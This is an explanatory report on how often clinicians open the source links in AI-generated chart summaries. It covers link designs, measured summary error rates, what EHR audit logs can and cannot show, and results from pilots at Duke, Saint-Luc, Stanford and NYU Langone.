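# Whether clinicians open the source links in AI chart summaries

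## What a source link is and why it was added to chart summaries

A patient's chart is the complete medical record, including doctors' and nurses' notes, test results, medication lists, and letters from other clinics. Hospitals keep and display charts in software called an electronic health record (EHR). Several EHRs now include a language model, a program that generates text, to condense a chart into an AI chart summary for clinicians. Many of these summaries have source links, also called citations, which open the note or passage that a statement is based on. The linked sentence, paragraph or data entry is the source passage. Checking a statement means comparing it with the chart, either through the link or by searching the record directly.

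Chart summaries are meant to help clinicians with long records. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which notes grew 60% longer over a decade and clinicians spent more than five minutes reviewing each chart. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that emergency physicians at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a Brussels hospital, need about 20 minutes per patient to prepare a consultation. Use of summaries has spread quickly. Epic, the leading American vendor of EHR software, says its Insights summaries are used over 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025.

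### When clinicians read summaries, and who answers for them

The most common setting for a chart summary is the hour before an outpatient visit. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes a tool that reviews recent notes and outside data and summarizes the relevant details, with references to the notes that discuss them. *From Notes to Knowledge*, a training presentation from the American children's hospital Akron Children's, gives the example of a clinician who is already running late and has a new patient to see. The summary in that example covers the past three years.

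Other summaries are written for a hospital stay. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) built one for patients admitted with heart failure. At the end of the stay, a model can draft the hospital course, the narrative of what happened to the patient since admission. *New AI Tools in Epic to Streamline Clinical Workflows* (HMH Maestro, 2026), a notice for hospital staff, describes that draft as a text for the clinician to review and edit. Clinicians also ask for summaries on demand. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that summaries were the most frequent request in ChatEHR, the chat tool inside Stanford Medicine's EHR, at about 30% of queries.

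Clinicians can check more of a summary from memory when they already know the patient. A physician who has treated someone for a week will notice a wrong diagnosis in the draft discharge summary without opening a source link. But a summary of many years of records is often the reader's first introduction to the patient. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) point out in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* that such a reader may struggle to tell a rare but true detail from a model error.

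The reader remains responsible in either case. Kahl and colleagues state that the physician must verify the summary and would be liable for acting on wrong information in it. Stanford stresses in its ChatEHR training video that users need to verify the output before basing decisions on it, and Akron Children's tells clinicians in its slides to review the content for accuracy.

An error at UC San Diego Health illustrates what that duty involves. In August and September 2024, ten physicians tried an Epic note summarizer on recent patient records in a test environment, and Kahl and colleagues analyzed their free-text comments on 147 summaries. One comment concerned a patient with aortic stenosis (AS), a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Cardiologists grade it as mild, moderate or severe, and the grade affects whether and when to replace the valve. The physician wrote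 that the assessment from the cardiology visit had "Severe" AS but the "summary said moderate AS". The article's discussion section reports the reverse, that the summary had "severe" in place of "moderate". The physician's comment is the better evidence because its writer had compared the note with the summary. If the comment is right, the model understated the disease, and a colleague who relied on the summary might have put off a referral. A reader could not have spotted the mistake from the wording alone, because "moderate aortic stenosis" is an ordinary entry in a chart.

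### Forms of source link

When a clinician wants to check a finding in a summary, such as "moderate aortic stenosis," the amount of work depends on where the link is and what it opens. In the counts below, each click is one action, and so is each search through an opened note.

The simplest form is a list of notes at the foot of the summary. The clinician guesses which note grades the valve, opens it, and scrolls or searches for the grade. This takes two actions if the guess is right and two more for each wrong guess. Oracle Health EHR has a similar form. Oracle's help page *Summaries* describes a hyperlink on each summary that opens a view of its sources, so that users can confirm the information without searching the chart manually. The link covers the whole summary, so the reader still has to work out which source bears on the valve.

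Saint-Luc's assistant shows its answer with the document sources folded into a collapsible list. One click unfolds the list, which shows titles and dates for records from the regional health network, and another click opens a document in a tab inside the EHR. The clinician therefore needs at least three steps: unfold the list, open a document, and find the line. The list can be long, because Griot and colleagues let the model draw on up to 20 of the hospital's own documents and the ten most recent from the regional network. A title such as "cardiology consultation" would narrow the choice considerably, but if the patient had six cardiology consultations, the clinician would still have to guess which one to open.

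With a link on each statement, the clinician does not have to guess which note it came from. Clicking the marker beside "moderate aortic stenosis" opens the right note, but the clinician must still find the passage within it, so checking the statement takes two actions. NYU Langone moved to links of this kind after a study of its own summaries, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. Searching a note of several pages takes effort, and Parambath and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of citations that lead only to a document. Duke Health's search tool, Scout, addresses it with evidence cards, which Gao, Balu and colleagues describe in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. Each card shows the span of the note that the model used, so the clinician does not have to search for it.

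In the fourth form, each sentence of the summary is itself a link. Parambath and colleagues built such an interface and tested its usability with 46 clinicians. A single click on any sentence opens the original note beside the summary, scrolls to the matching line and highlights it, so "moderate" and "severe" appear on the same screen.

The way the software finds that line limits what a highlight can prove. The program converts the summary sentence and each sentence of the originating note into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then calculates how closely each source sentence's list points in the same direction as the summary sentence's list (the cosine similarity, where 1 is the closest possible match) and picks the source sentence with the highest score. The program classes a match of 0.70 or above as "verified" and a lower one as "unverified", though an unverified sentence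 stays clickable. The developers chose 0.70 by clinical review of sample links and did not formally validate it.

The score measures resemblance, so two sentences that differ only in "moderate" and "severe" would score high. The software would probably highlight the right line in the cardiology note but class the false statement as verified. The link would let a clinician see the discrepancy at once, but only if they read the highlighted line. The interface also shows only one source sentence for each summary sentence, even when the summary draws on several sentences of the same note.

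None of the four forms helps much with what a summary leaves out. This gap is serious because the San Diego physicians commented on missing information 46 times and on hallucinated or erroneous information 5 times. One summary didn't mention that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarized notes listed it. Source links are attached to statements in the summary, so the omitted assessment had no link. A clinician might have come across it after opening the note for some other reason, which is a reason for links to show the surrounding text as well as the matching line.

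### How often summaries are wrong

The San Diego comments cannot supply an error rate because they record only what ten physicians happened to notice. The tool also ran on a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 that could handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of input and output together, a small fraction of what current models accept. Stanford's figures are more recent and more systematic. Shah and colleagues found 719 summaries in a 10% sample of ChatEHR conversations from September 9 to December 1, 2025, and counted the unsupported statements in them. The average summary had 2.33, of which 0.73 had no basis in the chart, such as a procedure that no note documents, and 1.60 contradicted it. The stenosis error would count as a contradiction.

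The number of unsupported statements varied widely around the average, and half of the summaries contained one or none. A pilot sample of 447 summaries from July 2025 had a similar average of 2.49 per summary. When the Stanford team read through the errors by hand, they found mostly confused sequences of events, mixed-up numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, and wrong inferences about the overall plan of care. Because these are errors of detail in plausible sentences, a reader who does not know the patient has little chance of spotting them unaided.

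The 2.33 may be too high, because the language model that produced it could have flagged statements the chart supported. That model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each piece of a summary with up to 200 similar passages from the chart and judged whether they supported it. Gao and colleagues applied the same prompts to Scout's output with a different model as judge, then checked the verdicts for five patients by hand. The chart supported all 170 claims the judge had accepted, but also 11 of the 17 it had flagged. If the same share of the Stanford judge's flags were wrong, the true figure would be nearer 0.8 unsupported statements per summary (2.33 × 6/17). This correction is rough because it relies on five patients and another hospital's software. Even at 0.8 per summary, a clinician who reads a dozen summaries in a day would see nine or ten unsupported statements.

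### What a check costs without links

ChatEHR did not link individual facts to the record when Stanford collected these figures; Shah and colleagues list such citations among their planned additions. Without them, a clinician has to search the chart to check a statement. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available measure of how long that takes, although the study was designed to collect human verdicts for testing automatic fact-checking software.

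Researchers in one study took hospital-course narratives for 100 patients, some written by the original clinicians and some by a language model, and split them into 13,290 statements. Three clinicians judged whether each statement was supported by the patient's notes, not supported, or not addressed in them. They saw one statement at a time and could search the notes by keyword in a PDF, but had no links to source passages. The work took 1,618 hours in total, or about 2.4 minutes for each of the 39,870 judgments.

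Taking 2.4 minutes to check a statement may be acceptable when only one is in doubt, but not for a whole summary. One of the model-written narratives, a single paragraph about a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection, contained 30 statements, 27 of which the fact-checking software judged supported. A clinician would need more than an hour to check all 30, compared with the five minutes or so that clinicians spend on a chart.

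The figure comes from careful annotation, however, and does not apply directly to a ward. The annotators had to reach a verdict on every statement, including those the notes never mention, and confirming that something is absent requires searching all the notes. The human-written narratives contained many such statements because the people who wrote them knew things that the available notes did not record. A clinician on a ward can give up early or may already know the patient. But the annotators also had an advantage over someone checking one statement in an unfamiliar chart, because each judged all the statements for a given patient, about 133 on average, and learned the chart along the way.

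On short single-fact statements from the model-written narratives, pairs of clinicians agreed 88.5% of the time. Agreement fell to 34% on statements that at least one of the three clinicians had marked "not supported". Some of that drop occurs because the second figure excludes statements that all three accepted, but it still suggests that clinicians often differ over whether a statement is wrong, even after spending time with the whole record.

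The case for adding a source link is that opening the right line should cut most of the searching. It also makes it practical for clinicians to check only the statements that look important, surprising or doubtful, and trust the rest. But the link saves searching only if the clinician opens it. People who work with automated systems are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves, and they may not check a statement like "moderate aortic stenosis", which is neither surprising nor obviously doubtful. Shah and colleagues worry that users may check less as they get used to AI-generated text, and they recommend that hospitals monitor how often users view source documents.

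In principle, the EHR's audit log, a time-stamped record of who opened or changed what, could help measure how often clinicians open source links. An opening rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts summaries or links. If a clinician opens one link in each of ten summaries, and each summary has 30 links, the rate is 100% by summary but about 3% by link.

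## What system logs can and cannot show about checking

To find out how often its clinicians check AI chart summaries, a hospital can ask them or read its software logs. Asking is easier, but Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, warn that survey respondents tend to give answers that make them look good. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, 56 health professionals who regularly used tools such as ChatGPT for their paperwork estimated that they verified 70.3% of the outputs line by line, which may be accurate but could also reflect this bias.

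The software writes logs while clinicians work, so the logs don't depend on clinicians' memory or honesty. But they record only actions on a screen, so they miss the reading that makes up much of checking.

### How an opened note appears in an audit log

*Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* explains that American hospitals keep audit logs because the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires them. The logs were originally meant to catch people looking at records they had no right to see. In Epic's EHR, every click that displays or changes patient data adds a row to a database table. According to *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation*, the row records the action, time, patient and user.

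*Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* includes sample rows from a system log. In one sequence, a health care worker views a patient's snapshot report at 06:33:11, the notes section at 06:34:41 and the list of encounters at 06:36:27. These entries show the worker's route through the chart, but they don't identify specific notes.

Some logs record which note a user opened. In *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic*, Chen, Hribar and colleagues (2021) used log entries that gave the user, the time and an identifier for each note opened. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* describes auditing software from Cerner, another EHR vendor, that stores the username, professional role and time for each note view. Even these entries don't track what a clinician reads within a note. If a clinician opens a three-page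 cardiology note, the log can't show whether they reached the line that grades the aortic valve.

Working out what log entries mean takes work too. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (Amroze, Field and colleagues, 2019) examined what primary care physicians did after opening a medication alert in their EHR inbox. Each alert had buttons that linked directly to summaries of parts of the patient's chart, so the study is a close precedent for counting opened source links. The team had no clear documentation of the log codes, so a physician opened alerts and chart sections for simulated patients, and a data manager looked up which entries appeared at those times. A hospital that wants to count opened source links would be wise to run the same test first.

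### What the summary tool's own log adds

An audit log may contain the same entry whether a clinician opened a note through a source link or from the ordinary list of notes. To tell the two apart, the hospital needs the summary tool to keep a second log that identifies the summary, the statement and the link. Rule and colleagues report that many EHRs already keep similar extra logs for other features, including the text templates clinicians use to write notes.

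The invented sequence below shows what each log might hold when a clinician checks the statement "moderate aortic stenosis".

| Time | What the clinician does | EHR audit log | Summary tool's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:02:10 | Opens the chart and sees the summary | User, patient, chart opened | User, patient, summary shown |
| 08:02:41 | Clicks the link beside the statement | User, patient, cardiology note viewed | User, summary, statement 7, link opened |
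| 08:02:45 | Reads the line that grades the valve | No entry | No entry |
| 08:04:30 | Reopens the note from the list of notes | User, patient, cardiology note viewed | No entry |

The audit log does not distinguish a source note opened through the summary's link from one opened later by another route, and the tool's log does not record the later opening. A researcher would need both logs, matched by user, patient and time. The tool's log matters even more if a link displays a short extract inside the summary window, because the software may have loaded that text along with the summary and the audit log might then show no separate opening.

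A tool's log can show whether clinicians check sources only if its designers chose to record the reader's actions. Stanford's ChatEHR stores data on every session, which Shah and colleagues use to follow response times, common tasks and error rates. For automated outputs, which ChatEHR produces without a user's request, they say they also track how often users open, view and copy a summary or report. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* proposes a very detailed log that would include the user's question, the documents the software retrieved and the passages behind each claim. An investigator could use it to trace a wrong statement to its origin. But the fields it lists all concern how the software produced the answer, and none would show whether the reader opened a source.

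Researchers usually can't recover an event that wasn't logged. For example, in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, a test of Epic's summaries at NYU Langone, Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025) could not measure how long clinicians waited for a summary because the EHR logs left out generation time.

### How closely logs match observed work

Researchers often use audit logs without testing them against what clinicians did. Rule and colleagues reviewed 102 articles based on EHR event logs and found that only eight reported any validation of their measures.

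In one of the more direct tests, *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU Using Audit-Logs*, Sinha, Stevens and colleagues (2021) compared the audit log with screen recordings of 31 clinicians in a children's intensive care unit, covering 91 clinician-days. The log measured how long people stayed logged in very accurately, with a median of 61 minutes a day compared with 63 in the recordings, and a correlation of 0.98.

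The logs were much less accurate for how long clinicians were active. The researchers used a common rule that counts any gap of more than a minute between log entries as one minute of work and the rest as idle time. This gave a median of 10 active minutes a day, compared with 47 in the recordings. Part of the gap comes from the recordings, where the researchers counted a clinician as idle only during a pause that ended in an automatic lockout, and so probably overstated activity. But the rule also leaves out time spent reading. If a clinician studies a long note for four minutes without opening anything else, the rule counts only one minute as work.

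This matters for source links because reading a source passage involves few clicks. Epic's own activity reports at that hospital used a much shorter cutoff, counting a user as inactive after five seconds without a click or keystroke. A clinician could easily spend longer than that reading a highlighted sentence and the lines around it.

*Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Yan, Husby and colleagues, 2022) compared log-based timings with observers' notes from 101 primary care visits to nine physicians. The two differed by less than 0.8 minutes. However, the team had adjusted its method on the same visits and had to estimate some steps from the observers' data, such as when a physician entered the room, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. The researchers call such steps "black holes" because they happen away from the computer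 and leave no entry in the log. In a study of checking, looking at a paper letter or asking the patient about a diagnosis would be a black hole.

Screen recordings can fill some of the gaps between log entries. In *Identifying Electronic Health Record Tasks and Activity Using Computer Vision*, Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues trained software to recognize what clinicians were doing in these recordings, and it classified their time by task with 94% accuracy. It was less reliable at separating activity from inactivity when little moved on the screen, as happens when someone is reading. These studies support using logs to establish that a clinician opened something and when, but none tested whether the clinician read it.

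### Three opening rates

The opening rate per link is the number of links opened divided by the number shown. The rate per summary is the share of summaries in which someone opened at least one link, and the rate per user is the share of users who opened at least one link during the period.

Suppose 100 clinicians receive 1,000 summaries with 20 links each. In 150 of the summaries, a clinician opens two links. These openings come from 40 of the clinicians.

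| Opening rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per link | 300 of 20,000 links | 1.5% |
| Per summary | 150 of 1,000 summaries | 15% |
| Per user | 40 of 100 clinicians | 40% |

From the same logs, a vendor could truthfully say that 40% of clinicians use the links and a critic that clinicians ignore 98.5% of them. The rate per user rises with the length of the study, because one click in a year is enough for a clinician to count as a user. It also doesn't show how unevenly clinicians check. All three rates would be the same whether the 40 clinicians each opened links in three or four summaries, or one opened them in 111 and the other 39 in one each.

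Published research has a similar problem with denominators. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The software drafted a reply to every patient message. According to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the professional could start with the draft, write a reply from scratch or use the usual reply screen. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts.

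But 80% of the messages never received a reply, so nobody could have used a draft for those. If the 19.4% refers to answered messages, staff used about 4% of all the drafts. If it refers to all messages, they used the draft for nearly every reply they sent. The first reading fits better with the study's description of use as low.

Audit logs suited this study well in other respects. They record each time someone starts with a draft, so the researchers could see use rise from 12% to 20% as the team refined the model's instructions. They also measured a 6.76% drop in the time taken to answer, despite a slight increase in the number of steps. By comparing the drafts' wording, they learned that physicians favored shorter drafts and support staff favored more empathetic ones. A hospital could study source links in the same way, matching each opened link to the wording of its statement to see whether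 clinicians check, for example, drug doses more often than family history.

The share of drafts used does not show whether clinicians compared the drafts with the chart, and the same limit applies to source links. A nurse who reads a draft, finds a mistake and writes a new reply counts as a non-user, although she has checked the draft thoroughly, while a colleague who sends a draft after a glance counts as a user.

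### Checks without clicks and clicks without checks

The rate at which clinicians open source links can understate how often they check the summary, because some checks leave no link click. A cardiologist who graded the patient's valve last month can check the grade from memory. Another clinician may open the echocardiogram report from the chart out of habit. If the tool shows the source passage when the pointer rests on a link, a clinician can read it without clicking, and a log that counts only clicks will miss the check.

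When a clinician opens no source, someone else may have done the checking. Chen and colleagues studied 9,775 follow-up visits to an eye clinic, before AI summaries existed there. The ophthalmologists opened a median of one earlier note per visit, and on average 2.6% of the notes available. In 51.6% of visits they opened no note from an earlier eye appointment. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as neglect. Technicians usually went through the chart first and began the new note, and technicians alone opened 38.9% of all the notes that anyone reviewed. The physicians could also rely on templates that gather data from the chart, and the log may not have captured these summary views.

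Matching the tool's log with the audit log would recover some of the missing checks. A researcher could count a check whenever a clinician opens the relevant note, by any route, soon after seeing the summary. The count depends heavily on the time allowed. Amroze and colleagues found that physicians looked at the patient's chart within five minutes of opening 33.8% of 616 alerts. When the team extended the window to the end of the next day and included alerts that a colleague had opened, the share was 67.3% of 799. The longer window includes physicians who return to the chart between appointments, but also those who open it for an unrelated reason. Researchers could roughly estimate the excess by comparing the share with how often clinicians open the same kind of note when they have no summary.

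Click counts can also overstate checking, because clinicians open links for other reasons. A clinician may believe the summary's statement about a heart valve and open the cardiology note to find out when the next scan is due. Another may click by accident while scrolling, or to see what the feature does. The time the note stays open helps rule out some of these cases, since half a second is too short to verify a valve grade. A note left open for two minutes is still weak evidence of a check, because the clinician may have been talking to the patient.

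There is no reason to expect missed checks and accidental clicks to cancel out. Missed checks could far outnumber accidental clicks in a ward where doctors know their patients, while the reverse might be true in a clinic that has just received the tool.

### The chance that link checking catches an error

Even a perfect count of checks would leave open whether clinicians check the right statements. For a wrong statement that has a source link, the chance that link checking catches the error is a product of two probabilities:

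P(error caught) = P(link opened, given the statement is wrong) × P(error noticed, given the link is opened)

The opening rate per link is an average over all statements, right and wrong, so it can differ greatly from the first factor. Suppose each of the 1,000 summaries contains two wrong statements, close to the average that Shah and colleagues estimated for ChatEHR. The 20,000 linked statements then include 2,000 errors. Suppose also that a clinician who opens the link to a wrong statement notices the error 80% of the time.

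If clinicians choose links with no sense of which statements are wrong, they open the links for 1.5% of the wrong statements, or 30. They notice the error in 24 of these, which is 1.2% of all errors. If their doubts are well placed and they open the links for wrong statements at five times the average rate, or 7.5%, they open 150 and notice 120 errors, or 6%. The log shows 300 opened links in both cases.

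At best, every one of the 300 openings would land on a wrong statement, and clinicians would catch 240 errors, or 12%. A low opening rate therefore limits what the links can achieve, since at least 1,760 errors would remain uncaught through the links in this example. Clinicians may catch some of those from memory or through the chart, and many may be harmless. Catching 120 errors in drug doses and diagnoses would also help patients more than catching 240 wrong dates, so a low opening rate alone does not show how good the checking is.

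The 80% is an assumption and may be too high. The clinicians in the VeriFact study often disagreed about which statements were unsupported. If readers noticed only 40% of the errors whose links they opened, every total above would fall by half. Logs cannot provide this figure, because they record an opened link the same way whether the clinician spots the mistake or misses it. Measuring it requires an experiment in which the researchers know where the errors are.

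A hospital can estimate the first factor from its logs if reviewers also judge a sample of statements. They need the share of opened statements that are wrong and the share of all statements that are wrong:

P(link opened, given the statement is wrong) = opening rate per link × (share wrong among opened statements ÷ share wrong among all statements)

In the second case above, half of the opened statements were wrong, compared with 10% of all statements, so clinicians opened 1.5% × (50 ÷ 10) = 7.5% of the wrong statements. Judging all 20,000 statements would take about 800 hours at the VeriFact pace of 2.4 minutes each. Judging the 300 opened statements and a random sample of 300 from the full set would take about 24 hours.

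## Reports from hospitals that use the summaries

Several hospitals have published figures on AI tools that summarize or search charts. The reports on Duke's Scout, Saint-Luc's assistant, Stanford's ChatEHR and NYU Langone's pilot of Epic's summaries give figures for users, queries, ratings or minutes, but none includes how often clinicians opened the source links. The evidence on whether clinicians check the tools' output is therefore indirect and comes from their comments, the errors they reported, and how often they clicked on other optional features.

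### Scout at Duke Health

Scout attaches a link to every claim, so Duke is in a good position to measure how often users open the links. Gao and colleagues ran a pilot from September 22 to December 31, 2025, in which 213 doctors, nurses and other staff submitted 6,641 queries. By the end, about 70 people were using Scout each week. Just over half of the queries were for a broad summary or chart review, and many of the rest were for a single fact.

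Those users must have seen a very large number of links. Five hand-checked Scout outputs from Duke's separate randomized trial contained 187 claims, or about 37 per output. The trial tasks involved long templates, so most pilot answers were probably shorter. But even at ten claims per answer, the pilot would have displayed about 66,000 links, enough to estimate separate opening rates for drug doses, diagnoses and test dates.

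Duke may already have data on whether clinicians open Scout's sources. According to the technical appendix, Scout logs all system interactions, though it is unclear whether these include clicks on the evidence cards that show the source text. Gao and colleagues published users' job titles and specialties, the kinds of question they asked, and their ratings. They plan to monitor Scout using clinicians who review its output, a growing collection of reviewed cases, and a language model that checks for errors. None of these methods tracks what readers do with the output, even though the team describes Scout as shifting clinicians' work from finding information to verifying it.

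### Saint-Luc's assistant

Griot and colleagues first gave the Brussels assistant to 28 senior physicians for a month. Eighteen used it daily, and five stopped after trying it. The hospital then opened it to all physicians, nurses and students. From May 8 to October 13, 2025, 1,028 people started 14,910 conversations, and about half of them used the assistant at least once a week. Searches for specific information made up 37% of the conversations and summaries 27%.

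Each answer came with a collapsed list of clickable sources. The team's dashboard tracks usage, response times, error rates and comments, but the report does not include how often users expanded the list or opened a document. The team also released an anonymized usage log, which contains only user codes and conversation start times, so outside researchers cannot calculate an opening rate from it. The hospital might be able to, because the sources open inside the EHR, which keeps its own audit log.

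The pilot physicians' comments show some checking. Griot and colleagues published all 47 ratings from the pilot, with the comments translated from French. One physician wrote that the assistant "did not accurately transcribe the surgical protocol" in a letter that described an operation on two eye muscles and gave the measurements for each. The assistant's description was vaguer and assigned both procedures to the same muscle. The physician almost certainly had the letter open or fresh in mind when writing that comment.

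Another physician wrote that the assistant had correctly listed palliative care as under consideration, even though the notes never mentioned it. This physician also seems to have compared the answer with the record. Neither comment shows whether its writer used the source list or went to the chart directly.

The comment about the eye operation came with a thumbs-up. A hospital that looked for errors by counting negative ratings would have missed it.

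A third physician asked whether the assistant could read imaging reports but not pathology reports. Pathology results were missing from some answers because the hospital's data feed had not indexed them correctly. A source list can prompt this kind of question because it shows the titles of the documents behind an answer, and a reader who sees no pathology report among them may suspect a gap. Lists can therefore help readers notice omissions in a way that links on individual statements cannot. A count of opened documents would miss this kind of check, since the reader needs only the titles.

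### ChatEHR at Stanford

ChatEHR, by contrast, had no links to individual facts in its first months. About 1,075 clinicians completed the training and used it in that period. How much they used it is less clear. Shah and colleagues report over 23,000 sessions in one place and 16,427 conversations containing 23,633 answers in another, although they define a session and a conversation as the same thing. The larger figure may be a count of answers. If Stanford later publishes how often clinicians open links per session, the rate would differ by about 40% depending on which count it uses.

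Some users who knew consumer AI tools expected ChatEHR to provide citations, which is evidence that clinicians want links. But they may not open the links often, even if they want the option of checking and trust a summary more because it has them.

In about 75% of sessions, the clinician asked one question and stopped after the answer. Users of a chat tool without links can ask it where a fact came from, but at most a quarter of sessions can have included that follow-up. The true share is probably much smaller, because people also ask follow-up questions to get more detail. Clinicians may have checked the answers in the chart itself.

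Stanford's estimate of ChatEHR's value shows why clinicians might not have opened the source links very often. The team assumed that each query saves ten minutes of searching the chart. At the VeriFact pace of 2.4 minutes per statement, checking four statements would take nearly all of that time. Clinicians on a ward may work faster, but anyone who verified the output thoroughly would still save much less than ten minutes.

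Clinicians can sometimes check an AI statement against stronger evidence than the chart. One pilot user described a lymph node biopsy that the team could not classify after almost 70 laboratory stains. ChatEHR found a diagnosis of a rare skin cancer in records from another institution. The team then showed the case to specialists in skin pathology, who checked that diagnosis against the tissue and reached a definitive one.

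By July 2026, ChatEHR had grown to more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, a web page from the Stanford group behind the tool. The page breaks usage down by role, medical service, time of day and task, but not by whether users viewed a source.

### MedAgentBrief at Stanford

A second Stanford tool, MedAgentBrief, did link its statements to notes. It drafts the hospital course for a discharge summary. From August 1 to October 11, 2025, it sent daily drafts by secure email to 11 hospitalists (physicians who specialize in hospital care) on a 24-bed unit that Stanford staffs at Sequoia Hospital. The physicians were free to ignore the drafts, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*. They used the drafts in 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

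*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool builds its citations. The model writes a first draft from the admission note and the last progress note, then works through the remaining notes in date order, tagging each statement it adds with the note it came from. After a final pass to remove unsupported claims, the software links each tag to the full text of its note, so a reader who opens a link still has to find the passage.

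The citations may also have been hidden by default, since the developers' *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary* has a control labeled "Show Citations" at the top. The sample has source notes at only seven points, including just one in its eleven-sentence opening narrative, although the developers may have removed others when they anonymized it.

The pilot emails may have looked different from this sample. If they followed the same design, a hospitalist had to turn on the citations and then search a whole progress note outside the EHR. Opening the note in the EHR, where the hospitalist had to complete the discharge summary anyway, would have been about as easy. The EHR's audit log would record a note opened there, but probably not one read outside the EHR.

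A conference abstract on the pilot, *MedAgentBrief*, lists the outcomes the team planned to measure: potential harm, use of the drafts, time spent on discharge summaries, time until the summary was complete, mental workload and burnout. The list does not include whether clinicians opened the citations.

The hospitalists nevertheless reported omissions in 25 of the 100 drafts they gave feedback on, inaccuracies in 20 and made-up content in 2. The researchers, quoted in TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, said typical omissions included plans for stable chronic conditions and doubts about a diagnosis. A physician who has been treating the patient can notice many of these from memory.

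But hospitalists do not always know their patients well. April Liang, a hospitalist and one of the researchers, told Stanford that the drafts helped her most with complex patients she met shortly before discharge. One draft drew her attention to a patient's anemia, which she had not been fully aware of, and source links are most useful for details like that.

The pilot also gives a reason to distrust clinicians' own estimates of how they work. On average, the hospitalists thought MedAgentBrief saved them more than ten minutes per discharge summary. The EHR's time logs showed that they saved at most three minutes, and two of the seven physicians with earlier data took longer than before. The researchers think revising a draft felt easier than writing from scratch, so physicians overestimated the time saved. A similar effect could inflate estimates of checking, such as the 70.3% figure from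 the survey of health professionals.

The hospitalists kept using the tool for six months after the pilot ended. Stanford switched it off in April 2026, before its EHR supplier introduced a similar one.

### Why nobody reported a wrong reference

Two of the pilots invited clinicians to report errors, and no clinician in either pilot reported a faulty citation. At NYU Langone, Silberlust and colleagues gave Epic's summaries to 22 volunteer clinicians starting in November 2024. The feedback form offered seven options, including one for references that did not match the summary. Clinicians gave feedback on 444 summaries and never chose that one. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), a synopsis for doctors, MedAgentBrief's users never reported a citation error either.

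This sounds reassuring, but clinicians can only report a bad reference if they open it. The number of reports to expect is:

expected reports = summaries rated × share with a wrong reference × chance that the clinician opens and reports it

In Duke's hand-checked sample, two of the 187 claims were true but lacked a proper citation, which gives a rough error rate of 1% for references. If NYU's 444 summaries had ten references each and the same error rate, about one in ten, or 44, would contain a bad reference.

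| Chance that a clinician opens and reports the bad reference | Expected reports from 44 summaries | Chance of no reports at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 | Practically zero |
| 10% | 4.4 | About 1% |
| 2% | 0.9 | About 41% |

On these assumptions, the absence of reports would mean that clinicians rarely opened references, or rarely reported the bad ones they found. But the assumptions come from Scout, a different tool, and Epic's references may have been better. If they were all correct, clinicians could have opened every one and still had nothing to report. NYU could find out whether they were by checking the references in a sample of the rated summaries.

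The feedback form may also have missed some problems. Clinicians could choose several options, but they made only 507 choices for the 444 summaries, so most summaries received just one. A clinician who found a bad reference in a summary that also left out a diagnosis might have reported only the omission. The MedAgentBrief result is even weaker evidence because it comes from 100 drafts. If ten of those drafts each had a bad reference, and a physician had a 10% chance of opening and reporting each one, there would be no reports about 35% of the time.

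Five of the 22 clinicians in the NYU pilot reported that they sometimes skipped full-length notes because of the summary. As a group, though, the clinicians were still reading charts, since average chart review time fell only from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance.

Six of the 17 clinicians with complete time data spent longer on review. Silberlust and colleagues suggest that the effort of evaluating the AI's output may be one reason, along with slow summaries and a poor fit with how some people work. If the first explanation is right, those six may have checked the output more than their colleagues did. Total review time doesn't show whether they did, because it includes everything a clinician reads in the chart before a visit.

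The NYU team also investigated the 13 summaries that clinicians had flagged as inaccurate or made up. Some contained serious errors, such as one stating that a patient was not taking blood thinners when the patient was. Several others were correct, and the clinician had overlooked the information in the chart. In such cases, a source link can stop a clinician from rejecting a true statement. The rate at which clinicians open links would count checks of both accurate and inaccurate summaries, so a high rate could partly reflect doubts about accurate ones.

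### Errors that a source can appear to confirm

The Duke sample also had a problem that opening more source links would not solve. After Gao and colleagues discarded the false alarms, six of the 187 claims still counted as unsupported. Two were the true statements with citation problems. The others were mainly symptoms placed in the wrong category or outdated information that a later note contradicted.

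Outdated information is particularly hard to catch by opening a link. Suppose a summary describes a patient's heart valve disease as moderate and links to a cardiology note from two years ago. The clinician opens the note, finds the word "moderate" and accepts the summary, although a scan last month graded the disease as severe. A date beside each link would at least show the reader how old the evidence is.

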